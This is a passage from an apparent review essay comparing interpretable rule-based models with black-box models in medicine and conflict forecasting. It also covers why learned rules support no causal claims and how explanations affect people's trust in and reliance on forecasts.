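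A study of heart patients shows a similar exchange of one kind of error for another. Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning models' assessment*, predicted which patients admitted with a heart attack or unstable angina would die within six months. They compared a set of crisp rules with GRACE, a points score that Portuguese cardiologists already use. Their main measure was the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, the square root of their product. The rules scored 74.7% and GRACE 72.1%.

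The rules had higher specificity than GRACE (76.6% against 62.1%) but lower sensitivity (73.4% against 84.0%). About one in ten patients in the dataset died. Among 1,000 such patients, the rules would miss about 27 of the 100 deaths and GRACE 16, but the rules would raise about 130 fewer false alarms. Sousa and colleagues say that missing a death is usually the worse error, so a cardiologist could reasonably prefer GRACE despite its lower overall score.

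The rules are also less transparent than they look, because a machine-learning model decides which of them to apply to each patient. The patient's estimated risk is the share of the applied rules that predict death. A cardiologist can read every applied rule but cannot see why the model left out the others. Sousa and colleagues did not test a black box that makes the prediction directly, so their study cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using the rules.

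### What fuzziness adds and what coarse labels lose

Capitoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling*, come closer to isolating the effect of fuzzy sets. They worked with medical experts to build a probability tree that predicts which of 2,599 people with chronic kidney disease would reach its final stage within two years. They ran the tree twice on the same patients, once with sharp cutoffs and once with fuzzy ones.

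| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with sharp cutoffs | 76.9% | 56.7% | 84.1% |
| Same tree with fuzzy sets | 77.2% | 62.2% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 74.6% | 53.1% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 82.7% | 52.2% | 93.5% |

Fuzzy sets barely changed the tree's accuracy, but they helped it find more of the patients who got worse. The tree still performed worse than logistic regression. One likely reason is that the tree reduced most measurements to two labels, such as high and low, whereas logistic regression used the measurements themselves. Fuzzy labels make the change from low to high gradual, but the tree still treats all fully "high" values of a measurement the same, however much they differ.

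The fuzzy tree had the highest sensitivity. The scores imply that about 26% of the patients reached the final stage, so among 1,000 patients the fuzzy tree would find about 26 more who reached it than logistic regression, with about 80 more false alarms. But Capitoli and colleagues used a 50% threshold for every model. Lowering the threshold for logistic regression would also have found more of these patients, and without an AUC for each model, we can't tell which offers the better trade-off between finding patients and raising false alarms.

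On their other task, recognising malignant thyroid nodules, the same four kinds of model were all between 96.3% and 97.1% accurate. When a problem is this easy for every model, a hospital loses almost no accuracy by choosing the one its doctors find clearest.

### Why ranges from different studies mislead

Reviews sometimes compare interpretable models with black boxes by collecting results from separate studies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of spasticity, a disorder in which damage to the brain or spinal cord makes muscles overactive. Eight studies used interpretable models, including fuzzy systems, and reported accuracies of 74% to 96%. Ten used black boxes without explanation and reported 87% to 95%.

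The ranges overlap, and Cao and colleagues suggest that the small gains from black boxes may not justify the loss of transparency. They also acknowledge that the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. The 74% comes from a 1998 study. The 96% comes from distinguishing stroke patients from healthy people, which is easier than grading the severity of spasticity. For the two fuzzy systems, the review reports how closely their output followed a clinical scale, not how often they were right, so the accuracy ranges may not describe fuzzy rules.

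Cao and colleagues also judged all 22 underlying studies to be at high risk of bias, and none had tested its model on patients from an independent dataset. Small studies without such a test tend to overstate accuracy, and may do so more for flexible black boxes, which can fit chance patterns more easily. The true gap could therefore be smaller than the ranges suggest, though it could also be larger.

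### Comparisons on the same data

A fair comparison tests both models on the same cases. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, using 12,172 intensive care admissions at a Dutch hospital. They wanted to predict which patients would return to intensive care within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward.

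The readable model has five crisp rules, with an average of two conditions each. Each rule defines a group of patients and gives the group's readmission rate. For example, 22.3% of patients with high urea and fast breathing were readmitted, compared with 1.9% of a group recovering from heart or chest surgery. On new patients, the rules had an AUC of 0.705. A random forest had 0.727, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects earlier errors, had 0.752.

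Part of this gap comes from having so few rules. About 3,200 patients in the training data fit none of the five rules, and the model gives them all the same risk of 5.9%. It therefore cannot rank these patients by risk, whereas XGBoost can give each one a different score. More rules would separate the patients better but would take longer to read. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because only about 160 patients in the test set returned to intensive care.

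Fuzzy rules have shown a similar pattern across collections of standard datasets. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) ranks several methods by average accuracy, with random forests first, XGBoost second and a fuzzy-rule learner third. The ranking does not show the size of the gap, which may be tiny on some datasets and large on others.

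The number of rules also affects accuracy and readability. In *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) tested a fuzzy learner that lets the user cap the number and length of the rules. On 40 datasets, it outperformed other explainable classifiers. But they note that fuzzy systems may need hundreds of rules to perform well, and that most existing rule-based methods do not match random forests or boosted trees such as XGBoost. A fuzzy model with hundreds of rules may be as accurate as a black box, but an expert could not read it before making a decision.

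Three more medical comparisons show how much the loss of accuracy varies. *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness* compares six models for detecting stiffness in the body's main artery. *Clinical risk stratification of stroke caregiver distress* predicts which people caring for stroke patients are in distress. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* describes one study that tried several models on the same patients. The table lists them with the results for intensive care and disputes between states.

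| Task | Readable model | AUC | Black box | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes, seven inputs | Two fuzzy rules | 0.81 | Support vector machine | 0.84 |
| Disputes, four inputs | Two fuzzy rules | 0.74 | Support vector machine, seven inputs | 0.84 |
| Return to intensive care | Five crisp rules | 0.71 | XGBoost | 0.75 |
| Stiff arteries | Decision tree | 0.81 | XGBoost | 0.94 |
| Stiff arteries | Logistic regression | 0.93 | XGBoost | 0.94 |
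| Distress in carers | Logistic regression | 0.73 | XGBoost | 0.89 |
| Catheter infections | Decision tree | 0.79 | Random forest | 0.79 |

The tie on catheter infections is the weakest result, because it comes from the same patients the researchers used to develop the models. The two rows on stiff arteries are more informative. A decision tree, which amounts to a set of crisp rules, performed far worse than XGBoost, but logistic regression was not significantly different from XGBoost. On that task, a developer could have used a simple model with almost no loss of accuracy, if the doctors were content to read a list of weights instead of rules.

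Capitoli and colleagues argue that doctors without statistical training find such weights hard to understand, and that rules are closer to ordinary language. That may be right, but a developer who wants rules may lose some accuracy by replacing the black box with a simple model of any kind, and then lose more by requiring that model to take the form of rules.

### Rudin's case for using the readable model alone

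Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that readable models should replace black boxes rather than be used beside them.

Rudin calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. The claim applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Rudin says complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data when it is carefully prepared.

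The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict arrests equally well. The length of the questionnaire also makes errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one.

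Rudin also argues that researchers are wrong to measure the accuracy lost to interpretability by comparing programs on one fixed dataset. In practice, people look at the results, correct faults in the data and try again, and a readable model makes those faults easier to see. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the programs differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

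Rudin also argues against surrogates. A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Rudin concludes that if the surrogate matches only 90% of the time, an expert who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. Using a surrogate also gives developers two models to debug instead of one.

Anyone who places separately trained fuzzy rules beside a black-box forecaster faces the same dilemma. If the rules are as accurate as the black box, the expert could use the rules alone. If they are less accurate, the expert needs to know when to ignore them.

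### How far the argument holds

Rudin's claim is about what often happens with structured data, and the comparisons above include both successes and failures. The results for stiff arteries support it, but those for carers in distress do not, since logistic regression was 0.16 behind XGBoost on ordinary tabular data. A random forest and a support vector machine did as well as XGBoost there, which suggests that the inputs interact in ways that a weighted sum misses. Rudin could reply that a better readable model might have captured those interactions, and that comparison did not include a rule set. But a hospital has to choose among models that exist, and it is up to whoever wants to remove the black box to find a readable model that matches its accuracy.

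The New York example is also compatible with using a black box for the final forecasts, because the benefit comes from having a readable model during development. If a readable model helps engineers find errors in the data, they can correct them and then train any model they like on the clean data. Rudin also accepts that developers can use black boxes along the way, for instance to learn what level of accuracy is possible. That seems a sensible minimum for any team that plans to rely on rules, because without such a benchmark it cannot know how much accuracy it is giving up.

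The argument is weakest for images, text and long series of measurements. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, although some kinds of interpretability can be built into such models without losing accuracy. A rule needs conditions that a person can name, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. The prostate rules avoid this problem because they use a rating that a radiologist has already given the scan. A rule about diplomacy could use the condition "the government has recalled its ambassador", but a person or program must first find that fact in the news.

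When a neural network detects the concepts that the rules use, the rules are readable but their inputs come from a black box. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues point out that the interpretability of systems that reason with detected concepts depends on how well the detection works, which is hard to assess. An analyst could follow every step from "ambassador recalled" to "high risk" without noticing that the network had misread an article about a retirement.

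Long series of measurements raise the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues condensed each patient's monitor readings, laboratory tests and medication records into 550 summary figures, such as the highest urea level or the average in the last 24 hours. Their rules and their black boxes all worked from these figures, so the comparison could not show what a neural network might have learned from the full sequence of readings, and it may understate how much accuracy is lost by using rules. The RUNES study did test rules on sequences of events, and a transformer was about twice as accurate as the rules alone on the Rolling Mill data.

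Rudin's dilemma also leaves out the case where two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. If the rules detect some disputes that the neural network misses, an analyst may do better with both than with either. This could be true in the dispute study, where the fuzzy rules raised about 1,440 more warnings than the neural network. The two models must therefore have disagreed about at least that many pairs of states, despite having almost the same AUC.

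An analyst can't tell from those totals whether to heed a warning that came from the rules alone. Suppose the fuzzy rules warned about every pair that the neural network flagged, plus about 1,440 more. Only 11 of the extra warnings, or about 0.8%, would have been right, which is lower than the rate of disputes in the test data as a whole. The analyst should then have ignored any warning that came from the rules alone. But if the two sets of warnings overlapped less, the rules could have caught many of the 89 disputes that the network missed, and a warning from the rules alone would have deserved a closer look. Tettey's dissertation does not report how often each model was right when the two disagreed, which would have settled the question.

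## Can the rules show what causes the outcome?

The published fuzzy rules do not support a causal reading, and their wording makes it hard to tell even what they predict. This matters because a government that hopes to prevent disputes needs to know what causes them. Tettey's dissertation has "Forecasting and Causal Interpretations" in its full title, and its abstract presents a plain-language version of the rules as the causal interpretation. Tettey and Marwala (2007), in *Conflict modelling and knowledge extraction using computational intelligence methods*, also describe conflict management as a field that needs causal interpretations, but they conclude more cautiously that both the fuzzy model and the neural network offer "some transparency".

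### The conflict rules as published

The simplified model has two rules:

- If democracy is low, the alliance is strong and the states share a border, then score = 0.390 − 0.387 × democracy − 0.919 × alliance − 0.795 × border.
- If democracy is high, the alliance is weak and the states do not share a border, then score = 0.423 − 0.125 × democracy − 0.562 × alliance − 0.235 × border.

As in any Takagi–Sugeno system, the final score is an average of the two formulas' outputs, weighted by firing strength. A score above 0.536 triggers a dispute warning.

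Neither rule ends in "dispute" or "peace", so an analyst has to work out the prediction from the formulas, which requires knowing how Tettey coded the variables. A border or an alliance counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Before training, Tettey subtracted each variable's average and divided by its range. A pair with a border therefore still has a value 1 higher than a pair without one, and the negative coefficients mean that a border lowers the score by 0.795 in one formula and 0.235 in the other. Specialists expect the opposite. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey, 2007), which uses the same data, states that a shared border should increase the risk of conflict.

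To see what the rules predict, suppose that half the pairs in the data had an alliance, half shared a border, and the average democracy score was 0, the middle of the scale. These averages are illustrative. The formulas would then give the following scores for states at the two ends of the democracy scale:

| Pair of states | Formula for allied neighbours | Formula for unallied non-neighbours |
|---|---|---|
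| Undemocratic, allied, border | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| Democratic, not allied, no border | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Undemocratic, not allied, border | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Undemocratic, not allied, no border | 1.44 | 0.88 |

In every row, both formulas give values on the same side of the 0.536 threshold, so the firing strengths cannot change the prediction. The model predicts peace for undemocratic allies with a common border and a dispute for democratic states without one. An analyst who read only the conditions of the rules might guess the opposite.

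A border also affects the firing strengths, because it makes the rule for allied neighbours apply more strongly. With these averages, this effect does not outweigh the negative coefficients, though in principle it could. An undemocratic, unallied pair scores about 0.65 with a border and at least 0.88 without one, whatever weights the system gives the formulas.

Tettey tested the model on a pair with low democracy, a weak alliance and a shared border, which according to expert knowledge should have a reasonable chance of conflict. The model gave the pair a score of 0.6743, above the threshold, and Tettey treats this as support for the model. But neither rule describes such a pair. The low democracy and the border come from one rule and the weak alliance from the other, so the score blends two rules that each fit only partly. If the averages were similar to those in the table, the model reached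 the expected answer despite the border, because the same pair would have scored higher without it.

The test also used an arbitrary value for trade dependency, a variable that does not appear in the printed rules, so Tettey may have run it on a different version of the model. Tettey recommends working with conflict specialists as a future step, which suggests that none took part in this study.

### A possible mix-up in the labels

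The odd result for borders may come from a labelling error. Marwala and colleagues say that every pair in the dataset either shares a border or includes a major power. A pair without a shared border must therefore include a major power, so the two variables cannot be positively correlated. Yet Tettey's table gives a correlation of +0.53, so either the table or the description of the sample must be wrong.

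Some columns may have been in the wrong order. Suppose the column labelled "border" actually held the distance between capitals, "alliance" held the power ratio, "capability" held the border and "distance" held the alliance. Nearly all the correlations in the table would have the signs that specialists expect. If the same mix-up affected the model, the rules would make more sense too. The rule for "allied neighbours" would apply to distant, unequal pairs and give them low scores, while the other rule would apply to nearby, evenly matched pairs and give them high scores.

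This is a conjecture, and the error might affect only the table. Anyone with the original files could check it quickly. But an expert who reads "the states share a border" cannot tell from the rule whether the number those words represent is actually a distance.

### How a real pattern can mislead

Even with correct labels, a learned rule describes only an association, so it can mislead anyone who assumes the association is causal. The earlier rule about peacekeepers and disputes could mislead readers in this way.

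One reason is selection, meaning that the way researchers chose the cases can create or reverse a pattern. Suppose the true yearly risk of a dispute were as follows:

| | No major power | Major power |
|---|---|---|
| No border | 1% | 5% |
| Border | 3% | 8% |

In this invented world, a border always increases the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs without a border and 1,000 pairs with one, and 10% of the pairs in each group include a major power. Disputes occur in 1.4% of the pairs without a border and 3.5% of the pairs with one.

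Tettey's dataset leaves out pairs with neither a border nor a major power. In the example, this removes the 9,000 safest pairs. The dispute rate for pairs without a border rises to 5%, while the rate for pairs with a border stays at 3.5%. A program trained on the remaining pairs would associate borders with peace. An analyst could correct this by looking at pairs with a major power separately, but the simplified model no longer includes that variable.

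Another reason is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the condition and the outcome. Two governments with similar political aims may be more likely to form an alliance and less likely to fight each other. Their alliance would then predict peace even if it made no difference.

States that expect a war may also stop trading with each other, so low trade would predict a dispute without having caused it. Marwala and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using each variable's value from the previous year. The trade figure then predates the dispute, but it may not predate the quarrel that led to the dispute.

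### Two models that learned from the same records

Tettey's "major finding" is that the fuzzy model and the neural network lead to consistent interpretations. In both, more democracy, more trade and an alliance are associated with peace. But both models were trained on the same records, so their agreement is weak evidence of what causes peace. If those records came from the invented world above, both models could lead to the same false conclusion that borders prevent disputes.

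The two models do not clearly agree about borders either. In *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict*, Marwala and Lagazio (2007) set all of a neural network's inputs to their minimum, which gave a 52% chance of conflict. They then raised one input at a time to its maximum. This changed the prediction to peace for every input except the border and major-power variables. The network therefore did not treat a border as a source of peace, whereas both fuzzy formulas do.

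Even the network's behaviour is uncertain. Marwala and colleagues describe the same test on a network with identical classification results, but report that only democracy and trade dependency changed the prediction to peace. They reversed the scale for borders and major powers, which might explain the difference, but they give the same starting figure of 52%. Their text still contains a query about whether that figure holds in the new analysis.

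Marwala and colleagues also retrained the network with one input left out at a time. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.79 without trade dependency, the largest drop, and to 0.81 without the border input. The remaining inputs could largely make up for the missing one. Readers could therefore infer different causes from models that use different inputs but are almost equally accurate, and they can't tell which inference is right from accuracy alone.

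### Conflicts avoided only in the model

Tettey then used the models to recommend ways of preventing disputes. An evolutionary search changed four inputs that governments might influence (democracy, alliance, capability and trade dependency) until the model predicted peace. The search succeeded for every dispute that either model had correctly detected. An earlier paper, *Controlling interstate conflict using neuro-fuzzy modeling and genetic algorithms* (2006), describes this as a way to "avoid 100% of the detected conflict cases".

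Marwala and colleagues also changed one input at a time for 286 disputes that their network had detected. Changing either trade dependency or capability "avoided" all of them, while changing democracy avoided 90% and changing the alliance 77%.

The search changed numbers in records of past disputes and recalculated the model's output. Its 100% success rate shows that the output is easy to change, but not that any of the changes would have kept the peace.

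Lenders face a similar problem in algorithmic recourse, which means advising rejected applicants on how to get a better decision. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts, which may improve their credit score but does not make them more likely to repay a loan.

Avasarala and colleagues model an action's effect on the inputs separately from its effect on the true outcome. In their model, the action that most improves the score for its cost depends on the weight the lender gives each input, the cost of changing each input, and how the inputs affect each other. It doesn't depend on the effect on the true outcome, so an applicant could take that action and be no more likely to repay.

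The recommendations for preventing conflict have another problem. Tettey concludes that countries with greater industrial capability are less likely to go to war. But the capability variable is the ratio of the stronger state's capability to the weaker state's, so it would not change if both doubled. Raising it would mean strengthening the stronger state or weakening the weaker one, which is very different from raising the capability of both.

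Tettey also presents the model's result on democracy as a step towards settling a disagreement between two scholars who found that democracies are less likely to fight and two who argued that democratisation makes war more likely. Both claims could be true if established democracies are peaceful but the transition to democracy is dangerous. The model compares pairs of countries by their level of democracy, and the search treats a higher level as something a government can simply adopt, so it ignores the transition.

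The success rates also cover only disputes that occurred. Marwala and colleagues' network gave 286 correct warnings and 6,851 false alarms, or about 24 false alarms for each correct warning. A government acting on every warning would usually see peace afterwards whatever it did, so even a useless policy would appear to work. Marwala and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms would cause waste and suggest ignoring low-confidence warnings. They also warn against applying the model blindly and want human experts to choose among its suggestions.

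### Marwala's rational counterfactuals

Marwala later turned this approach into a general method in *Rational Counterfactuals* (2014). A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In one of Marwala's examples, if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, George Bush would not have declared war on Iraq. Any event has many possible counterfactuals, and Marwala calls one "rational" if it changes the conditions in the way that best achieves a desired outcome.

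To find such a counterfactual, Marwala trained a Takagi–Sugeno model on the dispute data and searched for the inputs that brought its output closest to peace. The table shows the published example, with every input on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | Original case: war | Counterfactual: peace |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between capitals | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shared border | 1 | 1 |
| Major power | 0.4 | 0.4 |
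| Alliance | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Democracy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic interdependence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Capability | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A diplomat could not act on this counterfactual as written. The label for the 0.7 in the top row is ambiguous in the original, but its position suggests distance. If so, peace would depend partly on moving the two capitals much further apart while the countries stay next to each other. Some of the other values are also impossible under Marwala's coding, in which two states either are allies (1) or are not (0), and the major-power variable can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

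Restricting the search to realistic changes would fix those faults but not the main one, which is that the fitted model does not describe what happens when someone changes an input. Marwala writes a counterfactual as y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), meaning that if the inputs had certain values, the outcome would be y. This notation comes from work on structural equations, which do describe the effects of such changes. The fitted model describes the outcomes for pairs of states that already had those inputs. If states that choose to become allies were less likely to fight anyway, those outcomes can differ widely from what would happen if two other states were made allies.

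Counterfactuals about a single case are especially hard to establish. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which runs from observations to interventions to counterfactuals, and notes that counterfactual questions are generally harder to answer than questions about interventions. Even if researchers knew how much alliances reduce disputes on average, they would need further assumptions to say whether an alliance would have prevented a particular war.

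### The asthma rule

Reading a rule can still expose a dangerous pattern before anyone acts on it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned crisp rules from the data, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

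*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

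The rule therefore forecast well as long as hospitals kept treating these patients the same way. But the researchers planned to use the forecasts to decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive. High accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this risk, because they had all received the usual care.

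The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this pattern, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

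Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846. Like the rule learner and logistic regression, it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, a pattern that would have misled a hospital.

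The new model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too, but the original team had not recognised either one. Experts are most likely to question a rule that contradicts what they already know, and may accept an equally misleading one that sounds plausible.

Correcting a model does not reveal the true effect either. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, shows how to remove the effect of asthma so that these patients get an average risk. It calls this edit conservative because their real risk may be higher than average. Caruana and colleagues note that the curves change when inputs are added or removed, so if developers instead removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, related inputs such as wheezing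 could take over part of the pattern. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting the curves as causal.

### What a causal claim needs

A readable rule can suggest a cause to investigate, but the inputs that help most with forecasting are not necessarily the best causes to investigate first. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) compares the inputs' importance in forecasts with estimates of their causal effects. The most important input overall, the local level of food prices, had no detectable effect on the probability of a crisis three months later. Sudden outbreaks of conflict ranked lowest in importance but raised that probability by an estimated 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on which record of conflict events was used.

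Price levels can help a model tell places that are usually at risk from those that are usually safe, while a sudden shock may explain why a crisis begins when it does. Some developers of conflict forecasters now separate what helps a forecast from what causes the outcome. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents an interpretable model of conflict deaths, identifies the inputs that matter most to its forecasts but distinguishes their importance from a causal effect.

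Researchers have also tried to judge theories of conflict by how well they predict. In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) tested this approach on violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. They divided the region into squares about 55 kilometres across and forecast whether violence would occur in each square in each quarter of 2020. One group of inputs represented environmental explanations, such as drought and lost farmland, and another represented governance explanations, such as distrust of local government.

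Without data on past violence, both groups of inputs improved the forecasts, the environmental group more so. Once the model included past violence, neither group made any real difference. Because past violence already reflects the conditions that produced it, as Mittermaier and Gottwick explain, a real cause of violence can add nothing to the forecast.

They then applied feature attribution to the full model and found that governance mattered more than the environment, so the two methods ranked the theories in opposite orders. Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer the attribution, because a model that leaves out past violence represents reality poorly. But they add that such explanations are true only of the world as the model represents it, and that analysts should always supplement the model's warnings with qualitative analysis or other checks. The food-crisis results are another reason not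 to treat the attribution as a ranking of causes.

Theory can help researchers decide what to test. Suppose a rule associates alliances with peace. One theory is that a treaty restrains its members because they would lose a partner's protection if they fought each other. If so, treaties with stronger commitments should have a larger effect. Another theory is that friendly states simply sign more treaties, in which case ending a treaty would make little difference if the friendship survived. The rule fits both theories, so researchers would need evidence from outside the rule to test them.

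Researchers could look for pairs of states that lost an alliance for reasons unrelated to their own relations, such as the collapse of a wider bloc, and compare them with similar pairs whose alliances survived. The comparison could still mislead if the collapse also created new reasons to fight. Nobody could avoid this problem by assigning alliances at random, as medical researchers can sometimes do with treatments, although Caruana and colleagues point out that varying patients' care this way is usually unethical.

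The evidence is even harder to interpret when people act on the forecasts. Marwala notes that a warning may prompt diplomacy that prevents the conflict, or may escalate the situation if people misunderstand it. If diplomacy often worked, the records would show danger signs followed by peace, and a model retrained on them could learn that the signs were harmless, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was harmless. To guard against this, a foreign ministry would need to record the conditions before each warning, what it did in response, and the outcome.

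## Do rules help experts trust the right forecasts?

Even an accurate rule with a sound causal basis is useful only if people respond to it well. In published experiments, rules and other explanations usually make people trust a system more and feel that they understand it better, but there is much less evidence that they help people reject its mistakes. In one experiment, people followed a fallible system more often when its advice came with reasons, but they did not make better decisions.

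### Trust, understanding and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They can measure understanding the same way, or by asking people to predict what the system will do. Reliance is behaviour, so they have to measure it by counting how many right and wrong forecasts people follow.

Suppose a flood officer receives 100 forecasts of "flood" or "no flood", of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The officer decides correctly by following a right forecast or rejecting a wrong one. The table compares forecasts shown alone with forecasts accompanied by one of two invented sets of rules. The persuasive rules make every forecast more convincing, while the informative rules make the wrong ones easier to spot.

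| | Forecast alone | With persuasive rules | With informative rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Right forecasts followed, out of 70 | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong forecasts followed, out of 30 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 69 | 87 |

With the persuasive rules, the officer trusts the forecasts more but makes worse decisions. They gain 7 correct decisions by following more of the right forecasts but lose 12 by accepting more of the wrong ones. Following every forecast would have produced 70 correct decisions, one more than the officer made with these rules.

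Experts made 13 more correct decisions with the informative rules than with the forecast alone, but the improvement does not show in the trust rating or in the total number of forecasts they followed (69 instead of 68).

The effect of persuasion also depends on the forecaster's accuracy. If a share p of its forecasts are right, and the rules raise the share of right forecasts followed by a and the share of wrong ones followed by b, then:

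change in the share of correct decisions = p × a − (1 − p) × b

The persuasive rules change the share of correct decisions by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.05. If the forecaster were right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would raise that share by 0.075. Persuasion can help when a forecaster is nearly always right, although the officer then adds little to the forecasts.

Warnings of disputes between states are at the other extreme, since only 4.2% of the neural network's warnings in Tettey's dissertation were right. If rules led analysts to act on an extra 10% of its right warnings and an extra 10% of its wrong ones, they would respond to about 30 more disputes and nearly 700 more false alarms.

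### A small rise in trust

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in a system that recommends machine settings using Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for good settings by trying some and learning from the results. The 213 participants had to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooker by adjusting values such as the egg's mass and starting temperature.

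Each person first worked on three eggs with only the recommended values, then on three more with both the values and an explanation. Depending on the group, the explanation was a list of rules, a bar chart or a written text, and each group had 71 people. Each form showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. The rules gave a range only for the settings to adjust, much like the limits of a hyperbox.

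| Format | Trust total without explanation | Trust total with explanation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 | 3.5 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 | 2.6 |
| Written text | 59.3 | 60.9 | 1.6 |

Trust rose with every format, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant. The rules group started with the lowest score, and even with the rules its trust was slightly below the chart group's without a chart. The study therefore gives developers who only want to raise trust no reason to choose rules over a chart.

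People also did better at the task, cooking 54% of the eggs perfectly with an explanation and 29% without one. But the explanations were partly hints about where to look for better settings. People also always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test whether people would recognise and reject a bad explanation, so the results do not show whether the extra trust was appropriate.

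### Rules for insulin doses

A system that sometimes gives wrong advice is a better test of reliance. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked people without diabetes to imagine having the disease and choosing an insulin dose. A simulated system advised them to take more or less than usual, based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. Some participants saw if-then rules, some similar past cases, and some no explanation.

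The first experiment tested understanding by asking 45 people, after 18 practice cases, to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also rated their understanding higher than did people who had seen no explanation. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with success at predicting the advice (−0.007, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

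*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) relates explanations to what psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand a complex system. It also warns that the qualities that make an explanation effective can lead people to trust a system that does not deserve it.

The second experiment tested how 45 new participants relied on the system's advice, which was right two thirds of the time. After each of 18 practice cases, participants learned whether their decision had been correct. In the 30 test cases, participants who saw rules followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanations, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

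The evidence that rules increased compliance is weak. The result just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rules group who had followed the advice a third of the time. The evidence for past cases was stronger (p < 0.001). The researchers had predicted that rules would improve decisions and do little to persuade, which is the opposite of what they found.

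The rules did contain information that could have exposed the system's errors, which occurred because some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, the correct dose was higher than usual above 26°C, but the system recommended a higher dose only above 31°C. At 28°C, anyone who knew the correct threshold could have seen the mistake in a rule that displayed the 31°C threshold. Participants had to work out the correct thresholds from only 18 practice cases, whereas a specialist might already know them. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much rules would help an expert.

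### Predicting the system and making the decision

Many researchers test explanations with a proxy task, in which people use an explanation to predict the system's output instead of making their own decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of task. They showed people photographs of meals and used a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients.

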